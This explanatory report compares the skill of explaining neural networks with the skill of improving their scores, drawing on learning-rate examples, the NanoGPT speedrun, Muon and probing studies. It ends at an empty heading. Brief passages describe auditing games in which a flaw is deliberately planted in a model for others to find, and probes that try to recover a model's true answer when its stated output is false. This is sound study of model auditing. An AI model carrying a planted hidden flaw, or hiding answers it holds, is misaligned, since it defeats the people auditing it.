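# The supply of researchers who can explain neural networks compared with those who can improve their performance

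## The claim and the terms it uses

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task, such as telling a dog from a cat or continuing a sentence, from examples. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, billions of them in a modern language model, until the outputs are mostly right. Nobody writes the rules the network follows, so why it performs as it does is an open question. Research on these networks draws on both the ability to improve their performance and the ability to explain it. People in the field often remark that the first ability is common and the second rare, and some think the imbalance affects which research on AI gets done.

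Suppose two researchers receive the same network, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories. It labels 92 in every 100 correctly, but it labels any photograph that shows both a dog and a cat as "rifle". The first researcher tries to reduce the overall error. She adds photographs, enlarges the network, slows down its training, and keeps each change that helps. A week later the network labels 94 in 100 correctly. The "rifle" fault may well remain, because if one photograph in a thousand shows both animals, fixing it would raise accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The second researcher has to explain why the fault occurs. Somebody may have mislabelled a batch of training photographs, or the parts of the network that respond to dogs and to cats may jointly feed the output for "rifle". He pastes a cat into a photograph of a dog, switches off the suspected parts, and checks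 whether the "rifle" label goes away. If it stays, his explanation was wrong. After a week he may have a good explanation, while the network still labels 92 in 100 correctly.

The dog-and-cat fault comes from the "auditing game", an OpenAI exercise that *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes. One researcher alters a network, and another has to work out what changed by using tools to examine the network's internals, without seeing its mistakes. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei reports a similar, later exercise at Anthropic, the AI company he heads. A "red team" planted a flaw in a model, and several "blue teams" searched for it. More than one team found it, some with the help of tools that examine a model's internals.

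### Networks, loss and experiments

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide a learning system into four ingredients: an architecture, data, an objective that measures performance on the data, and an update rule. The architecture is the sequence of calculations that turns an input into an output, and the adjustable numbers inside it are the network's parameters, or weights. Training loss measures the network's error on the data it learns from. The update rule, or optimisation algorithm, changes the parameters to reduce that loss. *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* describes this process as scoring how bad the output is, then shifting the weights in whatever direction would have made it less bad.

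A network with a single parameter can show this. It multiplies its input by a weight, w, which starts at 1. The training data consist of one example, with input 2 and correct output 6. The network first outputs 2, an error of 4, so if the loss is the squared error, it is 16. The optimisation algorithm calculates the slope of the loss with respect to w, which is −16, multiplies it by a small step size, say 0.05, and subtracts the result from w, giving 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the loss 5.76. Two more steps reduce the loss to 2.07 and then to 0.75.

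Researchers also measure the same error on data they keep out of training, and call it the validation loss. If the held-back pair is input 1 and correct output 3, its loss falls from 4 to 0.19 over those three steps, although the optimisation algorithm never used the pair. But a large network can memorise its training examples, so that training loss keeps falling while validation loss rises.

The step size, or learning rate, is a hyperparameter, a setting that people choose and that training does not adjust. In the example, a learning rate of 0.3 raises the loss from 16 to 31.36 after one step, while 0.125 reduces it to zero. Someone who tried a dozen values could find 0.125 and get an excellent result without knowing why it worked. One line of algebra explains it: each step multiplies the miss by 1 − 2 × learning rate × input². The formula also shows that for a training pair with input 4,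 the same 0.125 triples the size of the miss at every step, which the dozen trials would not have revealed.

Nobody has a complete account of a network with billions of parameters. According to Simon and colleagues, the obstacle is complexity. Researchers can record every weight and loss value during training, but the ingredients of training interact in ways that defy simple calculation. Practitioners still train networks with methods they found largely by trial and error.

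For a language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale (10 and 2 in these two cases). A falling loss usually means a better network, but in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions, the loss can rise as the program improves. *Lessons from the trenches* gives the example of a program that balances a pole on a cart. As the program improves, it keeps the pole up longer, and the loss can grow with the length of the attempt.

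A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that people use to rank systems. An ablation is an experiment in which a researcher removes or disables one component to see what changes, as when the second researcher switched off the suspected parts of the photograph network. Interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Amodei gives the example of a model answering the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Researchers found that inside the model, activity standing for Dallas triggers activity standing for Texas, which together with "capital" leads to Austin.

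In this report, optimisation skill is the ability to change data, architecture, code or settings so that loss falls or a benchmark score rises. Investigative skill is the ability to find out why a network learns or does something, using experiments that could have turned out differently. Optimisers are people who rely mainly on the first skill, and investigators are people who rely mainly on the second. Investigation covers more than interpretability, because researchers can learn a lot about a network by varying its training data without looking inside it. *Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning (Sci4DL)*, a workshop at the large machine-learning conference ICLR, describes the approach in general terms as forming hypotheses about deep networks and then designing controlled experiments that can validate or falsify them.

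Investigators, like optimisers, can have a score to improve. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) writes that people who design architectures know their job is to lower perplexity for a given amount of computing, while people who work on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) struggle to say what would count as progress. He proposes a score for part of alignment. An AI agent plays an auditing game repeatedly with different tools, and a tool is good if it helps the agent find the planted flaw more often. This score counts correct diagnoses, whereas loss measures errors on a task.

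### Employers and job titles

Both kinds of researcher work for AI companies, universities, non-profit organisations and governments. Amodei lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as companies with interpretability efforts, along with a few specialised firms, non-profits, academics and independent researchers. Simon and thirteen co-authors come from universities such as Berkeley and Harvard, private research institutes and one company, Imbue. Some governments run institutes that hire technical staff to test AI models. Governments can also bring in outside experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends research agreements between interpretability experts and federal agencies and laboratories.

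The two most common job titles are research scientist and research engineer. Piskala (2026) compared job descriptions and hiring practice at six large employers in *The AI Roles Continuum*. Research scientists there usually have a doctorate and publications, and their employers expect original ideas from them. Research engineers typically don't need a doctorate but have to be excellent programmers. They turn ideas into working code and run training across many machines. In practice, each does a good deal of the other's work. According to *Research scientist vs. research engineer*, the distinction is mostly bureaucratic, and scientists have more academic prestige and often more pay.

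Neither "research engineer" nor "research scientist" corresponds to either skill. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advertises a single post under both titles, for somebody who will run experiments to "help us understand and steer the behavior of powerful AI systems". Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Discovery* uses the engineer's title for work on building an AI scientist, which largely means making models more capable. The scientist's title covers equally varied work. *A Cheat Sheet for Job Titles in the AI Ecosystem* (2025) defines an AI researcher as somebody who forms hypotheses and tests them, but the job in the OpenAI advertisement it uses as an example is to "develop innovative machine learning techniques". Piskala cites a research scientist at Meta, with a doctorate, whose job was mainly to write supporting software.

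Companies also change job titles for their own reasons. In 2018 the taxi-app company Lyft renamed its data analysts "data scientists" and its data scientists "research scientists", which *Understanding roles and titles* attributes to demand in the job market. Counting research scientists therefore does not give the number of investigators. Standard skill lists do not help much either. Piskala groups the skills that the various titles share under seven headings, including distributed computing, training efficiency and data pipelines. Experimentation is under the same heading as data pipelines, and there is no separate heading for diagnosing a trained network's behaviour.

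### The four premises

The claim that investigators are in short supply seems to have no standard statement, and most of the people whose remarks contribute to it asserted only part of it. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), a follow-up to a conference talk, describes a growing gap between the field's practical successes and its understanding of its own techniques, but attributes the gap to no single root cause. *Deep Learning*, an undated complaint on a McGill University page, criticizes researchers who tweak an architecture, run a benchmark and publish, leaving "hacks that few care to analyze or really understand". This does not establish that few researchers are able to analyze them. Amodei wants many more independent and academic researchers in interpretability, but that is a statement about need rather than supply. An older forum post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, comes closest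 to a claim about supply. It states that OpenAI would gladly have hired more alignment researchers than the seven or so on its team, but that few great ones existed. However, this claim covers alignment as a whole, which includes work that requires little investigative skill.

Put together, the claim has four premises:

1. The two skills differ enough that having one does not give the other.
2. Investigative skill is scarcer than optimisation skill, relative to the demand for each.
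3. Training and careers keep it scarce.
4. The scarcity changes which research people do.

The premise that the skills differ would be false if good optimisers diagnosed faulty networks as well as experienced investigators do, either immediately or after a few weeks' practice. The skills certainly overlap. *Can we safely automate alignment research* notes that many tasks with a score attached also require conceptual thinking, such as asking whether a measurement captures what it should. But *AI research is a max-performance domain* says that exceptional ability at one thing outweighs incompetence at the rest of a researcher's job. If so, somebody could have a successful career in optimisation without ever learning to investigate.

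Richard Ngo and Marks disagree about how far the overlap goes. Replying to Marks's post, Ngo argued that great science comes from new models of the world that nobody can score against the old ones, and that machine learning researchers pursue better numbers instead of deep explanations of artificial cognition. Marks answered that researchers who design reinforcement-learning algorithms do have deep insights into exploration and learning, and that solving a problem nobody else can solve is an excellent way to show an insight is real. If Marks is right about those researchers, people who spend years on optimisation learn a fair amount about how to investigate the way networks learn, though they may learn less about how to investigate why a particular network misbehaves.

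Headcounts are weak evidence of scarcity. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put the ratio of researchers who improve AI to researchers on the safety of advanced AI at about 300 to 1. That ratio describes what people were working on at the time, and doesn't show how many of those improving AI could have switched to safety. It also leaves out demand, and a skill that few people have is not in short supply if even fewer employers want it. The scarcity premise would be false if employers filled investigative posts as quickly as optimisation posts, at the same standard and without paying extra, or if many qualified investigators were competing for a few jobs. Interviews with employers by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, bear directly on this. If explaining networks and improving them turned out to take the same skill, any shortage would be a shortage of good researchers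 in general.

The third premise is that the shortage persists because of how people learn the work and what advances their careers. It would be false if newcomers became competent within months of ordinary study, or if supply rose soon after employers opened more posts. Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, was already blaming the academic credit system in 2019. Marks instead blames the lack of an agreed measure of progress, which leaves junior researchers unsure what to work on and makes the field hard to grow. Ngo agrees that this happens but disagrees about why. He thinks newcomers to a confusing subject ought to be unsure, and that a field making rapid progress is always hard to join. If Marks is right, better courses and clearer measures would help, but if Ngo is right, introducing a measure too early would produce researchers who are good at the wrong thing.

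The last premise faces the most competing explanations, since plenty of research might go undone for reasons unrelated to staff. *Quick Paper Review* reports pessimism about deep learning theory almost everywhere, both among people who build AI systems and among academics, including some who used to work on theory. A laboratory that expects nothing from a line of work will not start it, however many able people apply. *The Field of AI Alignment* offers another explanation, that selection favours people who do easy things, whether or not those are the right things. That could happen even in a field full of capable investigators. The premise would be false if a laboratory or funder gained investigators, kept the same budget, computing power and expectations, and its mix of projects did not change.

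## How explaining a network differs from lowering its loss

The first of the four premises is that a researcher can have one of the two skills without the other. A researcher trying to lower the loss can test a change by training the network, often within hours, and succeeds if the loss is lower than before with the same compute. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, calls this benchmark-driven engineering. The evidence is a gain in score, with ablations to show which change produced it. Such evidence shows where a method works and how well, but does not explain the mechanism. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, from Recursive, a company that automates such work, says these tasks are convenient because they have clear metrics, little variation between runs and quick feedback.

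An investigator wants to know why the loss fell, which training does not measure. He has to decide what to measure, work out what each possible explanation predicts, and find an experiment in which the predictions differ. He succeeds if one explanation's prediction holds and its rivals' predictions fail. He has failed if his explanation is wrong, whereas an optimiser can be wrong about why her change worked and still have a better network.

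According to Diaz-Rodriguez, an investigator starts with an idea about how networks behave, works out its "signature" (a pattern that should be visible if the idea is right), and designs an experiment to look for that pattern. One example starts from the mathematical result that infinitely wide networks change so little internally during training that a much simpler linear model reproduces their outputs. If this carries over to real networks, the linear model should match them early in training and diverge later, and it should match wider networks more closely. Researchers trained real image-recognition networks alongside their linear counterparts and saw the early match, but the experiment didn't improve any network's score.

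### A learning-rate schedule that works

A schedule sets how the learning rate changes during training. Suppose a team trains a small language model with a learning rate that falls in a straight line from its peak to a tenth of the peak, and the final validation loss is 3.30. A researcher trying to lower the loss then tries a schedule that holds the learning rate at its peak for the first 80 per cent of training and lets it fall to zero over the rest. The validation loss drops to 3.28, which means the model gives the correct next piece of text about 2 per cent more probability than before, on a geometric average. This drop of 0.02 is unlikely to be due to chance. On a similar task, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) measured a standard deviation of about 0.0015 between repeated runs, and the drop is about 13 times as large.

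The optimiser keeps the new schedule and looks for further improvements. She tries holding the peak for 70 or 90 per cent of training, and then a slightly higher peak. Or she shortens training until the loss is back at 3.30, which saves computing time. Each trial gives her a number to compare with the previous one, and she never needs to know why the schedule helped.

The investigator notices that the new schedule differs from the old one in two ways, and each suggests an explanation. First, the new schedule holds the learning rate at its peak for longer. This keeps the steps large, so the weights may get further from their random starting values and reach a better setting. Second, the new schedule ends at a lower learning rate. The optimisation algorithm calculates each step from a small random sample of the training data, so near the end the weights keep jumping around a good setting. The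 jumps shrink with the learning rate. The old schedule stops at a tenth of the peak, while the weights are still jumping, and the new one lets them settle. If this accounts for all of the improvement, the network had learned just as much under the old schedule.

Both explanations fit the 3.28 equally well. Further tuning won't separate them unless somebody varies the start and the end of the schedule independently, which takes two more runs:

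| Start of the schedule | Final learning rate | Expected loss if travel is the cause | Expected loss if jitter is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | A tenth of the peak | 3.30 (already known) | 3.30 (already known) |
| Long peak | Zero | 3.28 (already known) | 3.28 (already known) |
| Steady fall | Zero | 3.30 | 3.28 |
| Long peak | A tenth of the peak | 3.28 | 3.30 |

The results might also support neither explanation alone. If both new runs end at 3.29, travel and jitter each contribute about half of the gain. If both end at 3.30, the gain depends on having the long peak and the final drop together, and the investigator needs a new explanation.

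He could also take a different measurement by averaging the weights over the last few hundred steps of the old run, which largely cancels out the jumps. The averaged network should score close to 3.28 with no new training if jitter is the cause, and stay near 3.30 if travel is the cause. The test isn't obvious from the original result, and thinking of it is a good part of the skill.

Knowing the cause also helps predict how well the new schedule will work on other models. Larger samples of data make each training step less random, so if jitter is the cause, a team that already uses large samples should gain less from the schedule. The optimiser could learn this by testing the schedule, but she would need a separate run for every setting she cares about.

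### Conceptual, epistemic and operational rigour

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen separates three standards that AI research can meet. Conceptual rigour means clear terms and explicit assumptions. Epistemic rigour means establishing knowledge, and Nguyen divides it into reproducibility, predictability and explainability. Operational rigour means building systems that reliably meet a defined standard of performance, largely with benchmarks and safety procedures.

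Aeronautical engineers also practise operational rigour by testing aircraft thoroughly, but theory already constrains how an aircraft can behave. AI developers test systems whose failures no theory predicts, so Nguyen argues that in AI, operational rigour "substitutes" for understanding. This works because developers aim each change at the same score they use to measure progress, and they can improve that score without a theory of the system.

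Optimisation skill supplies operational rigour and part of the reproducibility that belongs to epistemic rigour. Nguyen adopts a distinction between reproducing a result and reproducing an inference. A colleague who reruns the new schedule and gets 3.28 again has reproduced the result. The inference that schedules with a long peak are better in general might still fail on another network or dataset. An optimiser who only has to improve this model doesn't need the inference to hold elsewhere, but an investigator wants to establish the general claim. Predictability and explainability come mostly from investigative skill.

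Neither explaining a network nor lowering its loss automatically makes a researcher rigorous about concepts, but a researcher can't get far in explaining a network without that rigour. For example, researchers had to define "has learned more" and "has settled" differently before they could use any run to distinguish them. A researcher trying to lower the loss can usually take her concepts from the benchmark, whose designers have already decided what counts as better. Nguyen thinks this works much less well for alignment, because alignment also concerns what a system must not do, including in situations that no benchmark covers.

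These are standards for results, and one person may well meet all of them. Several of the field's best-known results needed both skills.

### Scaling laws and hyperparameter transfer

A scaling law is a formula that relates a network's final loss to its number of parameters, its amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. In the simplest version, every tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the loss by the same factor. If runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power end at losses of 4.00, 3.60 and 3.24, the factor is 0.9, and a run with 1,000 units should end at about 2.92. Nguyen counts scaling laws among the few frameworks in deep learning whose predictions extend far beyond the data used to fit them. They have held across many orders of magnitude, although researchers still revise their exact form. A team can use them to forecast the loss of an expensive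 run before paying for it.

Finding such a law takes optimisation skill, because a badly chosen learning rate in the 100-unit run leaves its loss too high and makes the forecast inaccurate. But it would be odd to credit optimisation with the law itself.

Finding a scaling law takes investigation, because someone has to choose which quantities to plot against each other, propose a formula, and make a forecast that a larger run could contradict. But the law is not an explanation. Simon and colleagues put scaling laws in the same class as the laws of Kepler, Hooke and Ohm, which are simple regularities that people found by measurement, and they list predicting scaling laws among the open problems of deep learning theory. Someone who knows only the law can't tell why the factor is 0.9 and not 0.8, or which mistakes the network with a loss of 2.92 will make.

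Rules for carrying hyperparameters from small networks to large ones include more of the reason a setting works. In the one-weight network described earlier, each training step multiplied the miss by 1 − 2 × learning rate × input². In a network that adds up n weighted inputs, the sum of the n squared inputs replaces input². When every input is 1, that sum is n, so a learning rate of 1/(2n) removes the miss in one step. For 10 weights that rate is 0.05, which a researcher could find by trial. If she then used 0.05 on a network with 1,000 weights, the miss would grow 99-fold at every step. The formula gives her the right rate, 0.0005, without any trials.

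Real networks have many layers that affect one another, and no formula this short covers them. Theorists got further by studying networks as their width goes to infinity, where their behaviour becomes much simpler. Nguyen recounts how they used that limit to predict how the best learning rate changes with network size. Anyone can check the prediction by tuning a narrow network and a wide one separately. These results are an exception to Diaz-Rodriguez's complaint that theorems about idealised limits rarely imply anything observable in real networks. They came from investigative skill, but most of the benefit went to optimisers, who no longer have to search for a good learning rate at full size.

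### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public optimisation competition, entrants use eight Nvidia H100 processors to train a neural network as fast as possible to a validation loss of 3.28 or less on FineWeb, a large collection of web text (Jordan, *modded nanogpt*). According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the starting point was Andrej Karpathy's 2024 code for training GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI first built in 2019. That code took the equivalent of 45 minutes to reach 3.28.

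METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. By then the record was 86 seconds. In May 2026 djdumpling and two classmates at Yale submitted a run of 81.2 seconds. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports a best human time since then of 79.7 seconds, and 77.5 seconds for an automated research system.

METR sorted the records by how obvious the idea behind each one was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as switching to a newly released software library or adjusting a setting, account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. If these factors multiply, as they do in METR's breakdown by origin, all the deep ideas together contributed a factor of only about 1.5. So most of the gain came from competent engineering with existing ideas. This sorting doesn't directly measure investigative skill, since an obvious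 fix can require a careful diagnosis. For example, one of the shallower records followed an AI agent's discovery that compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that human contributors had missed for months. The list also leaves out failed attempts and whatever people learned from them.

djdumpling's account does include failures, and it shows how contributors reason. The team wanted to cut 30 of the 1,440 training steps, but the cut alone raised the average loss from 3.279 to 3.283, just over the limit. It needed a change that would lower the loss at almost no cost in time. In a language model, "attention" is the operation by which each piece of text collects information from earlier pieces. Its output partly repeats what the network already holds about the piece itself, and a published method subtracts the repeated part. The team applied this to three layers, and every run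 still ended slightly above 3.28.

The team suspected that full subtraction was too strong in some places. It kept the same three layers and changed only one thing, giving each of their 18 attention units a gate that training could set anywhere from no subtraction to full subtraction. The loss improved. Training had set the gates in one layer between 0.77 and 0.96, and those in another between 0.08 and 0.56. In an earlier experiment with a different adjustable quantity, training had pushed every value back to the default of 1.0 within 200 steps, and the team took this to mean that the existing design was already right in that respect.

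Two of the team's assumptions then turned out to be wrong. Removing the correction from a layer with small gate values brought no improvement, although the small values had seemed to show that the layer didn't need it. The gate values also didn't support the team's expectation that the correction would matter mainly in deep layers. The team extended the gates to all six eligible layers, which lowered the loss enough to offset the cut of 30 steps.

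The team reasoned causally throughout, changing one variable at a time and making predictions that could fail, but it stopped once it had broken the record. It doesn't report testing whether the subtraction helps because the subtracted part is redundant. Any adjustable control over the strength of each attention unit might have helped as much, and trying a gate that scales the whole output would have distinguished between the two explanations. The team's explanations of its failures are similar. For example, it suggests that several newer optimisation algorithms did badly because they need more than 1,500 steps to warm up. That is plausible and easy to test on a longer run, but a longer run wouldn't have helped with the record.

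Others have analyzed the speedrun afterwards. In *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, flukeskywalker rearranges its components to get "more insights", because the record mixes so many kinds of improvement.

### Muon

The speedrun's best-known product is Muon, an optimisation algorithm that Keller Jordan introduced. For each layer, an optimisation algorithm works out a table of changes to the weights. Muon replaces this table with the nearest "semi-orthogonal" one, which in effect makes all the directions of change equally strong (calwoo, *Muon*). Its designers had inspected the tables older algorithms produce and found that a few directions dominated them. They speculated that the weak directions matter for learning and that Muon strengthens them.

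That was the beginning of an investigation, but the designers left it as speculation and relied on the competition for evidence that Muon worked. When Muon entered the speedrun in October 2024, it made training 1.35 times as fast. Its steps take longer than those of AdamW, the standard algorithm, so anyone who found settings that made AdamW learn as much per step could have taken the record by switching back. Nobody did so over the next twelve records, which seven people set. This is better evidence than many papers on optimisation algorithms offer, because their authors often fail to tune the old algorithm as carefully as the new one. varunneal quotes Jordan as saying that he only trusts speedruns.

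The competition showed that Muon was better for one small network, but not whether it would stay better in larger ones. NVIDIA reports that developers have since used Muon to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-5, so it evidently remained useful. But Wen and colleagues, cited in calwoo's notes, tuned Muon and AdamW fairly and found that Muon's speed advantage shrank from 1.3 or 1.4 times in networks of up to 520 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. In *AdamW or Muon?*, Lingle compared the best runs of each at 4.7 billion parameters and got validation losses of 2.243 for AdamW and 2.237 for Muon. A tested account of why Muon works might have predicted this decline. People skilled at optimisation produced the algorithm and most of the evidence for it, but investigators still have to explain why its advantage shrinks.

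### How far the two skills separate

A sceptic could take the speedrun as evidence against the first premise. To save half a second, djdumpling's team formed hypotheses, isolated variables and gave up assumptions that failed. People who do this every week practise much of what an investigator does, and they find out quickly when they are wrong. Investigators get less of this feedback. Diaz-Rodriguez acknowledges the worry that researchers can unconsciously tune a tailored experiment until it confirms their preferred story, while a benchmark score is harder to distort in this way. The proposed remedy is a negative control, a condition in which the effect should be absent if the idea is right.

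Investigating large networks also takes strong engineering. Lingle compared Muon with AdamW at five learning rates each, which means ten training runs of a 4.7-billion-parameter network. An investigator who tuned AdamW badly would have found a large advantage for Muon and tried to explain an effect that didn't exist. Investigating questions like this one therefore requires skill at optimisation. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that small models are often enough if they show the predicted pattern clearly. That is true of the learning-rate example, but researchers can't use a small model to learn why an advantage fades with size.

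The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Good optimisers do reason about causes, and investigators of large networks have to be able to optimise. But investigators also have to work when no score is available, or after the score has already improved. They have to choose a measurement, name rival explanations, and design a run solely to answer a question. Speedrunners mostly stop before that stage because the competition gives them no reason to go on, so we can't tell from their record whether they would be good at it. If they could learn the rest in a few weeks, there would be far more potential investigators than people who now do the work.

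## The skills that reliable experiments on neural networks require

Whether a researcher who improves neural networks' performance could learn to investigate them within a few weeks depends on which skills she would need to learn. Experiments on neural networks go wrong in a fairly small number of ways, and investigative skill is largely knowing how to avoid them.

| Skill | Mistake it prevents |
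|---|---|
| Forming a hypothesis that can fail | Accepting an explanation that would have fitted any result |
| Choosing a measurement | Measuring one thing and drawing a conclusion about another |
| Estimating noise | Explaining a difference that chance produced |
| Comparing with simple baselines | Crediting an elaborate method with something a simple one does as well |
| Adding controls | Crediting training with a pattern that appears without it |
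| Intervening | Assuming that a network uses all the information it holds |
| Seeking rival explanations | Stopping at the first explanation that fits |
| Research taste | Spending months on a question whose answer changes nothing |

Some of these skills come from ordinary scientific training. *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, a workshop paper that borrows from physics, says that machine learning lacks hypothesis testing and uncertainty estimation. But a physicist who moved into the field would still have to learn which mistakes are easy to make with neural networks, including several that able researchers have made.

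### Hypotheses and measurements

A language model sometimes gives a false answer even when its internal activity contains the right one, so researchers want to find the right answer without relying on the model's output. In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed a method for doing this, called contrast-consistent search. They run the model on a question such as "Is Paris in France?", once with the answer "yes" attached and once with "no", and record the activations, which are the numbers that the model's internal units produce. They then train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input, to give each version a score between 0 and 1.

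The probe is trained without labels showing which answers are right. Training only pushes the two scores to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should, and pushes the lower one towards zero so that the probe doesn't give 0.5 for both. If p⁺ is the score for "yes" and p⁻ the score for "no", the loss is (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². For "Is Paris in France?", an accurate probe gives "yes" a score of 1 and "no" a score of 0, so the loss is zero. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, the method beat the models' own direct answers by 4 per cent on average.

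But suppose the probe gives the "yes" version a 1 if the question mentions a city and a 0 if it doesn't, and gives the "no" version the opposite score. "Is Paris in Spain?" then gets 1 and 0, "Is seven odd?" gets 0 and 1, and the loss is zero both times although both answers are wrong. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in 2023 that a probe can reach zero loss this way using any yes-or-no property of the question. They also produced the failure in real models by adding one of two irrelevant words to each text, after which the probe often learned to detect which word had been added.

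So a low loss could not have been evidence against the claim that the probe had found the model's beliefs. Low accuracy could have been, but accuracy was good. On ordinary questions, however, many properties go together with the truth, such as what most people think or what a character in the text thinks, so an investigator needs questions on which they differ to tell them apart. The method measured consistency, while the claim was about belief. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false positives in this kind of research, lists the general mistake as a mismatch between the quantity a researcher measures and the quantity the claim is about.

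### Noise between runs

Two training runs with identical settings end at slightly different losses because the starting weights and the order of the training data are random. A number called the seed determines both. On the speedrun's task, these differences were tiny compared with a drop from 3.30 to 3.28. Suppose a team compares the same two learning-rate schedules on a noisier task, where the standard deviation between seeds is 0.015. It trains three networks with each schedule, and the average losses are again 3.30 and 3.28.

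The difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of 0.015 × √(2/n), which is 0.0122 when n is 3. The drop of 0.02 is therefore about 1.6 standard errors (t ≈ 1.6). If the schedules were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about 18 times in 100 (p ≈ 0.18). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement runs from −0.014 to 0.054, so the new schedule might be worse.

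With ten networks per schedule and the same averages, the standard error falls to 0.0067, t rises to about 3.0, p falls to about 0.008, and the interval runs from 0.006 to 0.034. If the true improvement is 0.02, an experiment with three networks per schedule reaches the usual threshold of p < 0.05 only about one time in four, while an experiment with ten reaches it about four times in five.

Pairing the runs by seed can save some of that computing time. If the team trains one network on each schedule from the same seed, the two networks start with the same weights and see the data in the same order, so some of the random variation in their losses is shared and cancels out in the difference. If the paired losses have a correlation of 0.75, ten runs instead of twenty, in five pairs, give t of about 4.2 and p of about 0.014.

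A significance threshold is only meaningful if the team counts everything it tried. If a team tests twenty useless changes, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass p < 0.05.

The result from twenty runs makes chance an unlikely cause of the drop, but it can't show whether the weights travelled further or just jittered less at the end. A thousand more runs of the same two schedules would measure the drop very precisely but wouldn't help decide between these explanations.

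Running more seeds also doesn't remove an error that every run shares, such as a badly tuned learning rate for the old schedule. Physicists call this a systematic uncertainty and estimate it separately from statistical uncertainty.

*My Research Process*, a guide by Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recommends considering whether each observation was more likely under explanation A or explanation B, and not only whether the researcher's favourite explanation predicted it. Suppose the investigator runs the missing combination, a steady fall that ends at zero. The loss should be 3.30 if travel is the cause and 3.28 if jitter is. One run ends at 3.285. With a standard deviation of 0.015, that loss is about 1.6 times as likely if jitter is the cause, so an investigator who started at even odds should now give jitter a probability of 61 per cent. If ten runs average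 3.285, the ratio is about 85 and the probability is 99 per cent.

Those percentages assume that one of the two explanations is right. If travel and jitter each account for half of the drop, the expected loss is 3.29, and 3.285 is exactly halfway between that and the prediction for jitter alone. The ten runs rule out travel as the only cause, but they don't show whether the drop comes from jitter alone or from both equally. Nanda thinks that, early in a project, most of the probability should normally go to "something I haven't thought of yet".

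### Simple baselines

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to describe a language model's activations. It represents them as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a dictionary that can have a million entries. Single activations rarely correspond to a recognisable concept, and researchers hoped that each latent would. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed the activations from a few latents. This accuracy is easy to improve, and it may have little to do with whether the latents match the concepts the model uses.

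In 2025 two groups tried a harder test by asking whether autoencoders help with a practical task. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose detecting harmful requests. Their baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations. They expected a probe on a handful of autoencoder latents to do better on unfamiliar data, because with fewer inputs it should learn fewer patterns that hold only in the training set. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources.

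The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the other sources. The best probes on a single latent did worse. Probes on five or more latents nearly matched the linear probe on familiar data but, contrary to the prediction, lost more accuracy on unfamiliar data. The autoencoders had been trained on general text rather than the model's own conversations, so the team checked whether this had put them at a disadvantage by training them further on conversations. The results improved, but the linear probe still did better.

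*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared two imagined practitioners on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or grammatical sentences. For each dataset, one picks whichever of five standard methods does best on held-back examples, and the other can also pick a probe on autoencoder latents. With plenty of balanced data, the second practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average. Presumably some of those probes did best on the held-back examples by luck. The researchers also tried small and unbalanced training sets, where they thought ready-made concepts should be most useful, and again found no average improvement.

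Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for autoencoders. They tested one dataset and took each latent's highest value across the whole text, whereas Kantamneni's group had used only the last word or word-fragment. When Kantamneni's group switched to the highest value for 60 of their datasets, the share on which autoencoders performed better rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the autoencoders were now using the whole text, while the baseline still used only the end. Kantamneni's group then built a better baseline, a probe that learns which parts of the text to weight most heavily, and the share fell to 8.7 per cent.

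Bricken's group did have a baseline that covered the whole text, but they badly weakened it by taking the highest value of each activation, as they had for each latent. A latent's highest value may show that a concept occurred somewhere in the text, but a single activation usually doesn't represent anything in particular, so its highest value is close to meaningless. A researcher who treated both sides alike without thinking about what the numbers represent would have made the same mistake.

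*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results often fooled Kantamneni's group at first, because they wanted autoencoders to outperform simpler methods. The improvements disappeared when the group tried hard to find a strong baseline. For example, one latent responded to ungrammatical sentences in a standard grammar dataset, including many that the dataset labels as grammatical. It seemed that a simple method would miss these mislabelled sentences. An ordinary linear probe also found them, although the latent was considerably more accurate on them.

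### Untrained networks as controls

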